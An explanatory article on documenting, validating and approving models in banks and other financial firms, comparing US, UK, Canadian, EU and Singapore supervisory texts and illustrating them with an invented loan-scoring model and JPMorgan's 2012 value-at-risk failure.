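# Documenting and approving models and data in banks and other regulated financial firms

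## What a model is, how it can do harm, and who answers for it

Banks, insurers and investment firms use models to decide who gets credit, what a security is worth, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments look fraudulent. A model is a method that turns input data into estimates or other results using statistical, economic, financial or machine-learning techniques. A bad model can cost a firm a lot before anyone notices. Supervisors therefore expect firms to keep a register of their models, document how each one works, have independent people test it, and have a named person or committee decide whether the firm may use it and for what purposes. This is usually called model risk management.

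In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 2000 that dealt mainly with validation, the testing of models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) broadened the scope to a model's whole life. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Britain and Canada have their own versions. None of these texts is a statute, but most of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

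### What counts as a model

A credit-scoring model is a simple example. Its formula weighs facts about an applicant, such as missed payments, current debts and income, according to earlier borrowers' repayment records. The lender reads the resulting number as the likelihood that the applicant will repay.

A lender cannot check a credit score the way one checks an addition. If the score implies a 4% chance of default (failure to repay as agreed) and the applicant repays, that does not make the score wrong. The lender has to wait for many loans to run their course and then see whether about 4% of borrowers with that score defaulted. The British supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, therefore expects more checks on models than on other calculations. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) says firms should test any calculation behind a business decision for correct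 implementation, and for a model should also verify that its assumptions hold and that it suits the decision.

A spreadsheet calculation can be a borderline case of a model. Few people would call the sum of a bank's outstanding loan balances a model. A spreadsheet that also multiplies each balance by an expected loss rate of 3% still uses simple arithmetic, but somebody had to estimate the 3% from past loans, assuming that future loans will behave the same way.

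Supervisors would treat that second spreadsheet differently. The Federal Reserve now uses the word "model" only for complex quantitative methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An American bank could probably leave the 3% column off its register. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply *Guideline E-23* from May 2027. Its definition of a model is wide enough to include empirical and even judgmental assumptions. A Canadian bank would probably have to identify the spreadsheet as a model, though it could then rate the risk negligible and avoid most of the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority's approach falls between these two. It asks firms to consider model controls for rule-based methods that are both complex and important to business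 decisions.

A file's format does not determine whether it is a model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase was using a model built in spreadsheets to calculate how much one of its trading portfolios might lose. An error in one formula made the model understate the risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013).

Technical sophistication is also not a very good guide to danger. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent (software that can take actions) with authority to start transactions. It could present more risk than a sophisticated model that staff use only for internal drafting.

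### An invented loan model

A hypothetical bank has $45 billion in assets, including $1.5 billion in personal loans. It receives 100,000 loan applications a year and rates them with a simple scorecard, which assigns points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. The bank builds a machine-learning model to replace the scorecard and estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within 12 months.

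The method is gradient-boosted trees. Software builds many small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds their outputs together. A loan officer can recompute a scorecard result by hand and see which facts lost the applicant points. Doing the same with several hundred trees would take far longer and explain much less about the result.

The loan model meets every definition of a model above. The Federal Reserve expects the American guidance to matter most to organizations with more than $30 billion in assets, and the bank exceeds that threshold. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, but the loan model is neither.

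### A wrong model and a misused one

Model risk is the possibility of harm, mainly financial, from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated model errors and incorrect use as separate causes, which matters because they have different remedies.

Suppose the invented bank's historical data leaves out loans that it sold to debt collectors. Past default rates then look lower than they were, and the model's estimates come out too low. If the average estimate is 4% and the true rate is 6%, then once the whole $1.5 billion book consists of loans chosen using the model, about $30 million more of it will default within 12 months than the bank planned for. The model is wrong, and its developers have to fix it.

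A model with complete data and good estimates can still do harm if it is used for something it was not built for. Suppose the small-business desk starts running shopkeepers' applications through the new personal-loan model. The code has not changed and would still pass every test on personal loans, but nobody knows how accurate its estimates are for shops. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding on it. If the bank begins to advertise on a price-comparison website, a different kind of applicant may arrive, and the model ends up working outside the conditions it was built for. Better mathematics does not prevent such misuse, so the bank has to state in advance the purpose, population and conditions for which it has cleared the model (the approved use), and then monitor who uses it and on whom.

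These definitions describe harm from the firm's point of view. The Federal Reserve refers to adverse financial consequences, and the Prudential Regulation Authority adds breaches of law and damage to reputation. When a bank refuses an applicant because the estimate was too high, the applicant loses a loan and the bank loses only a little interest. The bank considers the applicant's loss mainly when it could become a legal or reputational problem, although OSFI lists effects on customers among the factors a firm may consider when rating a model's risk.

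### From purpose to retirement

A model's life has eight stages: purpose, data, development, validation, approval, release, monitoring and retirement. They need not follow in strict order. A model that does poorly in validation can go back to development, and a change in how a model is used can require the firm to reconsider its purpose.

At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending first states what the model is for and how staff will use its estimates. Data scientists collect records of past loans and check that the records are accurate and that the borrowers resemble future applicants. They then fit the model, compare versions, test the chosen one on loans they had held back, and document its assumptions and limits. Validators who took no part in this work examine the evidence and run their own tests. A committee reads their findings and approves, restricts or refuses the model's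 use.

Release means moving the model into the live lending system and confirming that it behaves there as it did in development. Monitoring compares the model's estimates with what borrowers later do. The first full set of 12-month outcomes is available only a year after the first loans, and the bank never learns the outcomes for applicants it turned away. At retirement, the bank switches the model off, warns everyone who depends on its output, and keeps the model and its documentation for a period in case it needs a benchmark or a fallback.

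Six roles share this work.

| Role | What the role answers for | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The model throughout its life, including its performance and its passage through validation and approval | Head of consumer lending |
| Developer | Designing, building, testing and documenting the model | Data science team |
| Validator | Testing the model independently and reporting on it | Validation team in the risk department |
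| Approver | The decision to allow, restrict or refuse use | Model risk committee |
| User | Relying on the output properly in business decisions | Loan officers |
| Internal audit | Checking that the whole arrangement works | Audit department |

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and Canada's OSFI both accept a model owner who is also the developer or the user. The PRA describes the owner as an accountable individual, whereas OSFI allows a whole unit to hold the role and describes the job largely as coordination. A named person seems safer, since responsibility spread across a unit is easy to lose in a reorganization.

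Approvers decide on the recommendation of validators, whom OSFI calls model reviewers. Internal audit checks whether this process is working. An auditor at the invented bank would check whether validation took place on time, whether the bank's register of models is complete, and whether the validators have the skill and rank to be heard, but would not refit the trees. The Federal Reserve and OCC said in 2011 that auditors who had done some of the validation themselves should not help judge the overall system.

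### Effective challenge

Supervisors expect validators to provide "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Reviewers need all three, because a skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has a reason to go easy on it, and an independent reviewer whom everyone ignores can't get it changed.

Developers know their model better than anyone, but they are poor judges of it because they have already persuaded themselves of its assumptions. Users can't fill that role either, because the Federal Reserve and OCC observed that they tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to object when an error works in their favor. In the invented bank, loan officers with sales targets would soon complain if a model refused too many people, but would have less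 reason to complain if it refused too few.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show what happens when challenge fails. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the chairman of the subcommittee that investigated the losses, describes the events. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on companies' creditworthiness. The bank limited these bets by their value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets. In 2011 the office's head of credit and equity trading asked the office's own senior quantitative analyst for a new value-at-risk model, to get lower figures.

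In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank for four days in a row. Its staff rushed the new model through instead of cutting the positions. The bank's Model Review Group approved it with questions still open about how it operated and how the bank would implement it. The portfolio's measured risk fell by half on the day the model took effect. The portfolio's face value tripled in the first three months of the year, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. In May the bank withdrew the model after finding that it was inaccurate and that staff had been typing trading data into its spreadsheets by hand. By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion.

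JPMorgan had a formally independent review group, but the group lacked influence. OCC examiners later found the bank using 40 value-at-risk models that its own validators had disapproved. Another model had run for several years without approval because its developers never supplied the documents the reviewers had asked for and the reviewers never took the matter to senior management.

A warning from a different model was also dismissed. At the end of February 2012, a model from the bank's central research office estimated that the Chief Investment Office could lose $6.3 billion over a stressed year. A senior risk manager in the investment office called the result "garbage", but testified a year later that it had proved accurate. One accurate result is weak evidence that a model can estimate losses in roughly the worst year in a hundred, but heeding the warning in March would have prevented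 some of the largest trades.

The letter advocated stricter capital rules and less freedom for banks over their models, but its account of the approval is hard to dismiss because it draws on internal emails, interviews and the bank's own admissions. The amount of the loss is weaker evidence of the harm the model did. The new model removed a limit that would have obstructed the trades but did not place them, and nobody can say how much the traders would have lost if the limit had stayed.

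At JPMorgan, the pressure for a convenient number came from superiors. The US securities regulator, the SEC, alleges in a complaint that a developer at the investment firm Two Sigma deceived the firm by manipulating models it used to invest clients' money, and gained millions of dollars in pay by doing so (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). A validator with no stake in the result is a safeguard against both pressure from superiors and deceit by developers.

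An independent validator needs time to learn what the developer already knows. The 2011 guidance therefore let developers and users do some validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The Federal Reserve has since put even less weight on who reports to whom, holding that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is. That is reasonable, but rigor is harder to see from outside than a reporting line. The older guidance offered one useful sign of influence, a record of models that the bank changed because of validation. If a team has no such record, either the developers' models needed no changes or the team has no influence.

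### Four documents

All this work leaves paper behind, and four kinds of document are easy to confuse.

- An inventory entry is the model's line in the firm's central register, with its name, owner, risk tier (the category that sets how much scrutiny it gets), approved uses and next review date.
- A model card is a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, test results and limits, while a factsheet holds the same sort of facts in a structured record that several roles, and often software, fill in over the model's life.
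- The development document is the developers' full account of data, method, assumptions and tests, in enough detail for a stranger to the model to understand how it works and where it fails.
- The validation report is the validator's own account of what they examined, what they found wrong, and whether the model needs changes or limits on its use.

The inventory entry for the invented loan model might take up a few lines in a database, while the development document might run to well over a hundred pages. The model record is everything written down about the model, including these four documents.

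## What financial supervisors expect

How much documentation a firm must produce depends first on who supervises it. A banking group usually consists of several companies, each of which answers to the authority that licensed it. A group with a bank in Ohio, an insurer in Toronto and a lender in Dublin may have to meet three sets of expectations for the same software.

Which texts apply to a firm depends on its supervisor and, for several of them, on whether the firm is above a certain size or holds a particular permission. The firm also has to check whether its method meets the text's definition of a model or, in some places, of AI. The texts differ in legal force too. A statute or regulation binds a firm directly, and the firm can be fined for breaking it. Most texts on model risk are guidance, in which a supervisor describes the practice it wants to see. A firm that ignores guidance has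 not broken the law, but what the supervisor may do about it varies a great deal from country to country.

### The United States

Three agencies supervise American banks. The OCC oversees national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Reserve oversees state-chartered banks inside the system as well as bank holding companies. When the agencies issue joint guidance, each publishes it under its own number. The 2011 guidance on model risk was SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC. The FDIC adopted it only in June 2017, with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

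SR 11-7 covered developing and using models, validating them, and governing the whole process. Related documents included a handbook for OCC examiners and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. Banks and their vendors relied heavily on this guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On April 17, 2026, the agencies withdrew all of it, along with a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, and replaced it with a single document, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. SR 11-7 therefore no longer applies, even where a bank's policy or a vendor's brochure refers to it.

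SR 26-2 takes up its topics in much the same order, with a separate part on products from outside suppliers, but its tone is milder. Where British supervisors write that firms "should" do something, the American agencies now tend to write that "sound practice involves" it or that banks "benefit from" it. For example, they describe keeping a register of models as common industry practice.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but that figure is not a cutoff. The Federal Reserve adds that the guidance may also matter to a smaller bank with many models, complicated models, or business outside traditional community banking. The OCC's covering bulletin states that the guidance applies to all community banks, "subject to the limitations discussed in the guidance", so it formally covers a $5 billion bank with ordinary models but has little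 practical effect on it. A $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app using machine-learning scores should probably treat the guidance as a larger bank would.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model by adding the word "complex" to the 2011 wording and excluding simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. They left out generative AI and agents too, but said they planned to issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds. They expect the guidance to be most useful for the models behind a bank's significant business lines and operations.

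In the sentence that attracted the most attention, the agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who finds that a bank has not validated a model therefore cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2.

That is only partly new. In 2021 the three agencies adopted regulations on the role of guidance that bar examiners from criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with any guidance document. The Federal Reserve cites those regulations in a footnote to the sentence. SR 11-7 was therefore formally unenforceable for its last five years. But the agencies had never said so in the model guidance itself, and a bank's model risk team could point to SR 11-7 when a business head asked why validation had to take three months. The business head can now quote SR 26-2 in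 reply.

In the same footnote, the agencies kept the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". The scope of the second power depends on the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, which the OCC and FDIC changed in August 2026.

### The United Kingdom

The British text, supervisory statement SS1/23, has been in force since May 17, 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms incorporated in the UK that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. This permission must cover credit risk, market risk or counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay). Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risks they take, and many calculate the amount from percentages fixed by regulators instead of using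 their own models. SS1/23 does not cover insurers, credit unions or the British branches of foreign banks.

Once a firm is covered by SS1/23 because it has permission to use its own models to calculate capital, the expectations apply to every model that informs its business decisions, including models unrelated to capital. They also apply across the group, including overseas branches and subsidiaries. A British bank that uses its own models to calculate capital for mortgages would have to bring a personal-loan model under SS1/23 too, while a competitor that uses the fixed percentages could build an identical loan model without SS1/23 applying to it.

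This is an odd cutoff. The PRA had first proposed to cover all banks, in proportion to their size. PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the reply to the 26 responses, confined the statement to firms with the permission because the PRA had not finished defining the small "simpler-regime" firms that were to get lighter treatment. The PRA promised to come back to the other firms, and pointed out that every firm is already expected to manage the risks of its models as it would any other risk.

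SS1/23 consists of five principles, each with more detailed expectations beneath it.

- A firm identifies its models and classifies them by risk.
- The board promotes a culture of managing model risk, sets the amount of it that the firm will accept, and approves the policy.
- Developers follow standards for designing, selecting and testing models.
- Independent validators challenge models continuously, and whoever approves a model makes sure that the firm acts on their recommendations.
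- The firm has procedures for models that perform badly, such as adjusting their results or restricting their use.

The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output need not be a number. Respondents who knew SR 11-7 well, perhaps American banks, had asked what the PRA meant by this. The PRA answered that it wanted to include systems such as those that recommend products to customers. A program that reads a customer's transactions and suggests a savings account is therefore a model under the PRA's definition, but it would count under the American one only if it produces a quantitative estimate along the way.

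The PRA also expects the firm to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. British law already requires banks to give certain top jobs, called senior management functions, to people approved by the regulators, and to record what each of them is responsible for. Under SS1/23, the firm picks the most senior person responsible for the risks from its models and adds the framework to that person's statement of responsibilities. Respondents to the consultation thought this would usually be the chief risk officer. The firm may share the role between several people, and they may delegate the work, but they remain accountable for it. The owner of each model still has their own duties.

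SS1/23 is a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), so it contains expectations rather than rules. But the PRA's rules require banks to manage risk effectively, and SS1/23 sets out what the PRA thinks that means for models. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can also discipline the responsible senior manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A British chief risk officer therefore has a personal reason to follow SS1/23 that an American counterpart does not have for SR 26-2. Each firm must assess itself against SS1/23's principles at least once a year, plan how to fix any gaps, and report the assessment and plans to its board. The PRA does not routinely collect these assessments but expects to receive them on request.

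The PRA revised the statement in April 2026, and the revision is much smaller than the American one. PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), which gives the exact wording of the changes, adds only one sentence to SS1/23, stating that the expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal models. A firm that receives this permission for the first time still has 12 months to comply with the expectations. According to PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), the new sentence clarifies the policy without changing it.

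Another change in the same package matters more in practice. Banks also run stress tests, which model how they would fare in a severe recession, and an older statement, SS3/18, sets out principles for these models. Firms with internal-model permission now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 instead. The PRA describes this as removing a duplicate requirement. In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, Lagan sees it as closing a gap, because stress-test models now have to meet the same standard as models for credit and market risk. Lagan wrote the article for Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that sells advice on the subject. Both descriptions can be true, since a firm files one fewer assessment but assesses itself against a longer list of principles.

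Finding the current wording of the PRA's *SS1/23* takes some care. On August 5, 2026, its page in the regulator's online rulebook still had a notice that the revised version was not there yet, with directions to the Bank of England's website. Other sites still host copies of the 2023 text. The two versions differ by one sentence, but a reader cannot tell that from the old copy alone.

The PRA has not written separate model rules for AI. On October 20 and 22, 2025, it met chief risk officers from 21 regulated firms to discuss how SS1/23 applies to machine learning (PRA, 2025). Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England writing to government ministers, say the participants came from some of the largest regulated firms, so we can learn little from the meetings about smaller ones. In the slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025),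 officials presented the risks they had seen and asked whether firms' existing policies were enough to deal with them.

The Bank held three other sessions in late 2025, one for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, according to Bank of England (2026). Firms have reason to prefer broad principles and to be polite about them in front of their supervisor, so their complaint about differences between countries is more informative. They said that having to satisfy British, American and EU texts at once raised their costs and kept them from using the same AI system across borders. Breeden and Woods wrote in April 2026 that the PRA intended to build on SS1/23 during the year.

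### Canada

Canada is moving in the opposite direction from the United States by extending its guidance on model risk to more institutions. OSFI's 2017 guideline covered only deposit-taking institutions. Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions, adding life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. OSFI considered including federally regulated pension plans but decided against it, partly because the plans have other guidance on managing risk.

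OSFI expects firms to apply E-23 in proportion to their size, complexity and risk, and to how much harm their failure could do to others. E-23 has no dollar threshold, so a small insurer with a handful of pricing models would have to comply, but with a much shorter process than a large bank's.

OSFI organizes the guideline around three outcomes: people across the institution understand and manage model risk, the effort they put into a model is in proportion to its risk, and their controls cover the model's whole life. Under the first outcome, OSFI asks for evidence that the institution has the people and structure to understand and manage model risk. Senior management has to find staff with the right skills, "particularly for novel technologies, like AI".

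During the consultation, firms told OSFI that its definition of a model was too broad. In the letter published with the final text, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition broad on purpose. It instead narrowed the requirements, so that only models with more than negligible risk need to go on a firm's register and through the full process. Some respondents asked whether they could leave out low-risk uses of generative AI, such as having ChatGPT summarize documents. OSFI did not exempt these uses but left firms to rate their risk themselves. The guideline's principles are the same for every kind of algorithm.

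This way of limiting the work seems better than the American one, under which a firm can exclude a method by definition and may never look at it again. A firm that rates a method negligible has at least recorded that it exists and why it seemed harmless. However, this approach requires many small decisions. A large bank may have thousands of spreadsheets that contain an estimate, and someone has to go through them before concluding that most don't matter.

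OSFI first proposed giving firms one year to prepare, and firms asked for three. The transition period is now 18 months, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*. E-23 is guidance, like the British statement, and OSFI uses "should" throughout. It does not include the American promise not to criticize, so an OSFI supervisor can raise a departure from E-23 with a firm and press the firm to correct it.

Firms in Quebec may also need to consider a guideline on model risk that the province's regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, issued in June 2025 with immediate effect. It is largely aligned with E-23, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' publications. Some insurers fall under both guidelines, and the article advises them to follow whichever is stricter on each point.

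### The European Union and Singapore

The European Union is the exception among these jurisdictions because its regime includes a law specifically about AI. The AI Act of 2024 treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores and pricing their life and health insurance. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. The act does not regulate most other models in a bank, however much money depends on them. Its purpose is to protect people's safety and rights, so it covers harm to refused applicants, which bank supervisors tend to treat as secondary.

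Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up the technical documentation described in Annex IV before the system goes into use, and to keep it up to date. The provider is often a software company, but a bank that builds a credit-scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A provider that fails to meet its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

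These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027.

The AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It does not define a model for this purpose. Gradient-boosted trees clearly qualify as AI systems. An old scorecard probably doesn't if a credit officer chose the points from experience, but there is a fair argument that it does if a statistician estimated them from past loans.

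The European Central Bank (ECB) revised its guide to internal models in July 2025, adding a section on machine learning for the first time. The guide covers the models that large banks use to calculate their capital, and it explains how the ECB interprets the legally binding capital rules. Although the guide itself is not law, a bank needs the ECB's permission to use such a model and risks being refused if it disregards the guide. A loan model that only decides who gets credit is outside the guide's scope. If the bank also wants to use that model's estimates to calculate capital, the ECB will expect the bank to understand the model and justify its complexity.

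In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft covers all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including generative AI and agents. Firms would have 12 months to comply from the day MAS issues the final version, so a firm there needs that date to work out its deadline. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offense and carries no penalty, but how well a firm follows guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of how risky the firm is.

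### The texts compared

| Text | Who is covered | What counts as a model | Binding force | Is AI in scope? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: SR 26-2 / Bulletin 2026-13 | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Yes, except generative AI and agents | April 17, 2026 |
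| United Kingdom: SS1/23 | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with internal-model permission | Quantitative method with numerical or other output | Expectations, backed by general rules and a named senior manager | Yes | May 17, 2024; revised April 23, 2026 |
| Canada: E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Any use of statistical techniques or of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions to turn data into results | Expectations | Yes | May 1, 2027 |
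| European Union: AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, including credit scoring | AI system that infers outputs from inputs | Law, with fines | AI only | December 2, 2027 for credit scoring |
| European Union: ECB guide | Large banks with internal models for capital | Internal model for calculating capital | Guide to binding rules; the bank needs permission | Yes, if the capital model uses it | Revised July 2025 |
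| Singapore: MAS guidelines | All financial institutions | AI models, systems and uses | Guidelines that affect MAS's view of the firm | AI only, including generative AI and agents | Draft November 2025; 12 months from final text |

If the invented bank, with its $45 billion in assets, holds a national charter, its loan model falls under the OCC's version of the American guidance, and the Federal Reserve supervises any holding company above the bank. If the bank buys a small British lender that uses the fixed capital percentages, SS1/23 will not cover the lender. A federally regulated Canadian subsidiary would have to apply E-23 from May 2027 and give the model its own risk rating rather than copy head office's. OSFI expects a separate rating because a model that is minor for the parent may cover most of the subsidiary's business. If the bank starts using the model to score people in Ireland,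 it will need the AI Act's technical documentation by December 2027.

A group in this position can write a separate policy for each country or apply the strictest supervisor's standard everywhere. The second option is simpler to run and avoids the embarrassment of one subsidiary using a model that another has rejected. But it also makes American staff do work that no American supervisor asks for, which has been harder to justify in budget discussions since April 2026.

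### The dispute over the American change

The agencies justify the change by arguing that a single standard suits banks poorly. Two banks can run similar models with quite different risks, and a practice that works at one may be useless at the other. There is some evidence that bankers or examiners had come to treat the old guidance as a checklist. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its model guidance did not require them to validate every model annually. The 2011 text had never required this, but evidently enough bankers or examiners believed it did that the OCC saw a need to clarify.

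The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, makes a similar complaint about supervision in general. It criticizes the "matter requiring attention", a written notice in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. These notices are not formally binding, but in its view they often work as orders. A bank that needs its supervisor's goodwill, for instance to get a merger approved, is unlikely to argue over whether it must validate a minor model this year or next.

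Critics fear that making supervision less rigid will also make banks less disciplined. One of them is Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who has voted against several of its recent changes. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, Barr (2026) warned that regulators were putting less weight on how banks manage risk and more on their current finances, which show trouble only after it has arrived. He reported that matters requiring attention at the largest banks had fallen by the end of 2025 to about half their 2024 level, while the share of large banks rated as well managed had doubled under a more lenient rating system. In a November 2025 speech, he had argued that ratings based only on harm that has already happened will miss future problems (Federal Reserve, 2025).

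Barr's figures cover every kind of problem a bank can have, and the drop in notices came before SR 26-2, so they do not bear directly on the new guidance. Notices halved within about a year, which looks more like a change in the examiners than in the banks, though banks could in principle have fixed their problems. Another complaint, made in an opinion piece in American Banker, is that the agencies left bankers to sort out AI, and especially AI agents, for themselves. Making the existing guidance enforceable would not address that complaint, because it is about what the guidance omits.

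Examiners can still inspect a bank's models and ask for validation reports, but to require anything they must now show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC and FDIC defined an unsafe or unsound practice in a rule issued on August 27, 2026 and effective November 2. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) calls this the term's first binding definition in regulation. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), it must also either have already done harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

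The same rule sets a uniform standard for matters requiring attention. The OCC (2026) says in its press release that examiners are to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Since model risk management consists largely of these, this priority may affect it more than SR 26-2 does. Examiners can still raise lesser concerns as "supervisory observations". The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but, according to Crowell & Moring, has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

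The invented loan model shows how hard this standard is to meet. Suppose the bank skips validation, and a gap in its data goes unnoticed and leads to about $30 million of unexpected defaults. If the bank has $4.5 billion of equity and recovers nothing from the defaulters, it loses less than 1% of that equity. An OCC examiner who discovers the missing validation before the loans default would have to argue that it is likely to cause the bank material harm, and would probably lose the argument. Under the British or Canadian text, a supervisor of a covered firm could raise the missing validation without first estimating the damage.

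Examiners can sometimes rely on binding law instead of guidance. American lenders must tell refused applicants the specific reasons for the decision. If the invented bank cannot work out from several hundred decision trees why it turned someone down, it may be breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, regardless of what SR 26-2 requires. Capital rules also require a bank to validate its own models if it uses them to calculate capital for trading risk. These duties leave gaps. The notice rules would not catch an error that makes a loan model too generous, and the validation rule does not cover a loan model that plays no part in calculating capital.

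JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are awkward for both critics and supporters of the new approach. The older guidance, SR 11-7, had been in force for nine months when the bank rushed its new value-at-risk model into use, and it did not prevent the best-known failure of model approval in American banking. Critics of the new approach therefore cannot assume that stricter guidance produces better models. But the $6.2 billion loss was only about 3% of JPMorgan's equity, so a lawyer for the bank could argue that even this did not materially harm its financial condition. Intervention would have been most useful in January 2012, before the large losses, but an examiner could then have shown little more than an unfinished review.

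Defenders of the change can reply that banks have their own reasons to look after their models. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy that works for banks, argues that a bank with durable controls based on each model's importance will be able to adopt AI faster than one that treats model risk mainly as a compliance issue. That incentive is plausible for a bank as a whole over several years. It is less convincing for a manager whose bonus depends on launching a product by a deadline, and it did not restrain the JPMorgan executives who wanted a lower risk figure.

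The agencies have the better argument on small banks and minor models, where a missing report seldom matters and the cost of producing one is easy to see. The critics seem to me more persuasive on moderately important models at large banks, because errors in these models can cost tens of millions of dollars without counting as a threat to the bank.

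## Registering a proposed model and rating its risk

At the invented bank, work on the loan model begins when the head of consumer lending fills in a form describing the method, the data and the decisions the model will affect. The model risk team then decides whether the proposal counts as a model, whether its risk is negligible and, if not, which risk tier it belongs in. The team does this before anyone fits the model, because the tier determines how much testing and documentation the developers must plan for. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, drawing on their experience as consultants and former bank supervisors, write in *Model risk tiering* that owners often ask for a tier before or during development for this reason. The first rating is provisional, and OSFI lets firms confirm it later, at validation or approval.

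### Finding models and setting the harmless ones aside

A proposal form only brings in a new model if the people building it know it is a model and are willing to say so. OSFI therefore expects firms to survey the whole institution periodically for new models, including ones from outside suppliers.

Some of the models a firm finds will pose little risk. Suppose the invented bank has a model that forecasts calls to its phone line so that managers can plan shifts. If the forecast is wrong, some customers wait longer. A Canadian firm could use the exemption for negligible risk, as long as it approves and tracks each case. A useful record would give the reason for the exemption, who approved it, and what would end it, such as managers starting to use the forecast to staff the fraud hotline. Similarly, the Federal Reserve accepts that for a model a bank considers immaterial, the bank may do little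 more than identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material.

A model that runs only once or twice a year isn't necessarily a good candidate for exemption. OSFI warns that it can be riskier than it seems if staff run it outside the bank's live systems, where the usual controls don't apply.

### What goes into the register

OSFI sets a minimum of six fields for every model a firm identifies, even one with negligible risk, and eleven more for models in the inventory.

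| Field | Required for | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID | Every identified model | To tell apart models with similar names |
| Name, key features and use | Every identified model | To let someone from another department understand what the model does |
| Risk rating | Every identified model | To look up how much testing and monitoring the model needs |
| Owner | Every identified model | To know whom to call when something goes wrong |
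| Developer | Every identified model | To find the people who can explain and repair it |
| Origin | Every identified model | To separate in-house models from bought ones, whose code the firm may never see |
| Version | Inventory | To match test results to the code that is running |
| Deployment date | Inventory | To work out which decisions the model affected |
| Reviewer (validator) | Inventory | To check that this person took no part in development |
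| Approver | Inventory | To check that they had authority for this tier |
| Dependencies | Inventory | To trace an error to or from other models |
| Data sources | Inventory | To find all the models that a faulty source would affect |
| Approved uses | Inventory | To recognize misuse |
| Limitations, including exceptions | Inventory | To warn users where the estimates are unreliable |
| Latest review date | Inventory | To see how old the evidence is |
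| Monitoring status | Inventory | To spot a model that is performing badly or that nobody is watching |
| Next review date | Inventory | To plan validators' work and catch overdue reviews |

The British list is less precise but asks for more in places. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants the inventory to compare a model's intended use with its actual use, and to list unfixed problems from validation. It also asks for the model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data developers used to estimate it. If the invented bank's past loans were all below $40,000, an application for $90,000 would fall outside the loan model's boundaries. The Federal Reserve lists no fields and asks only for enough information to understand model risk, for each model and in aggregate.

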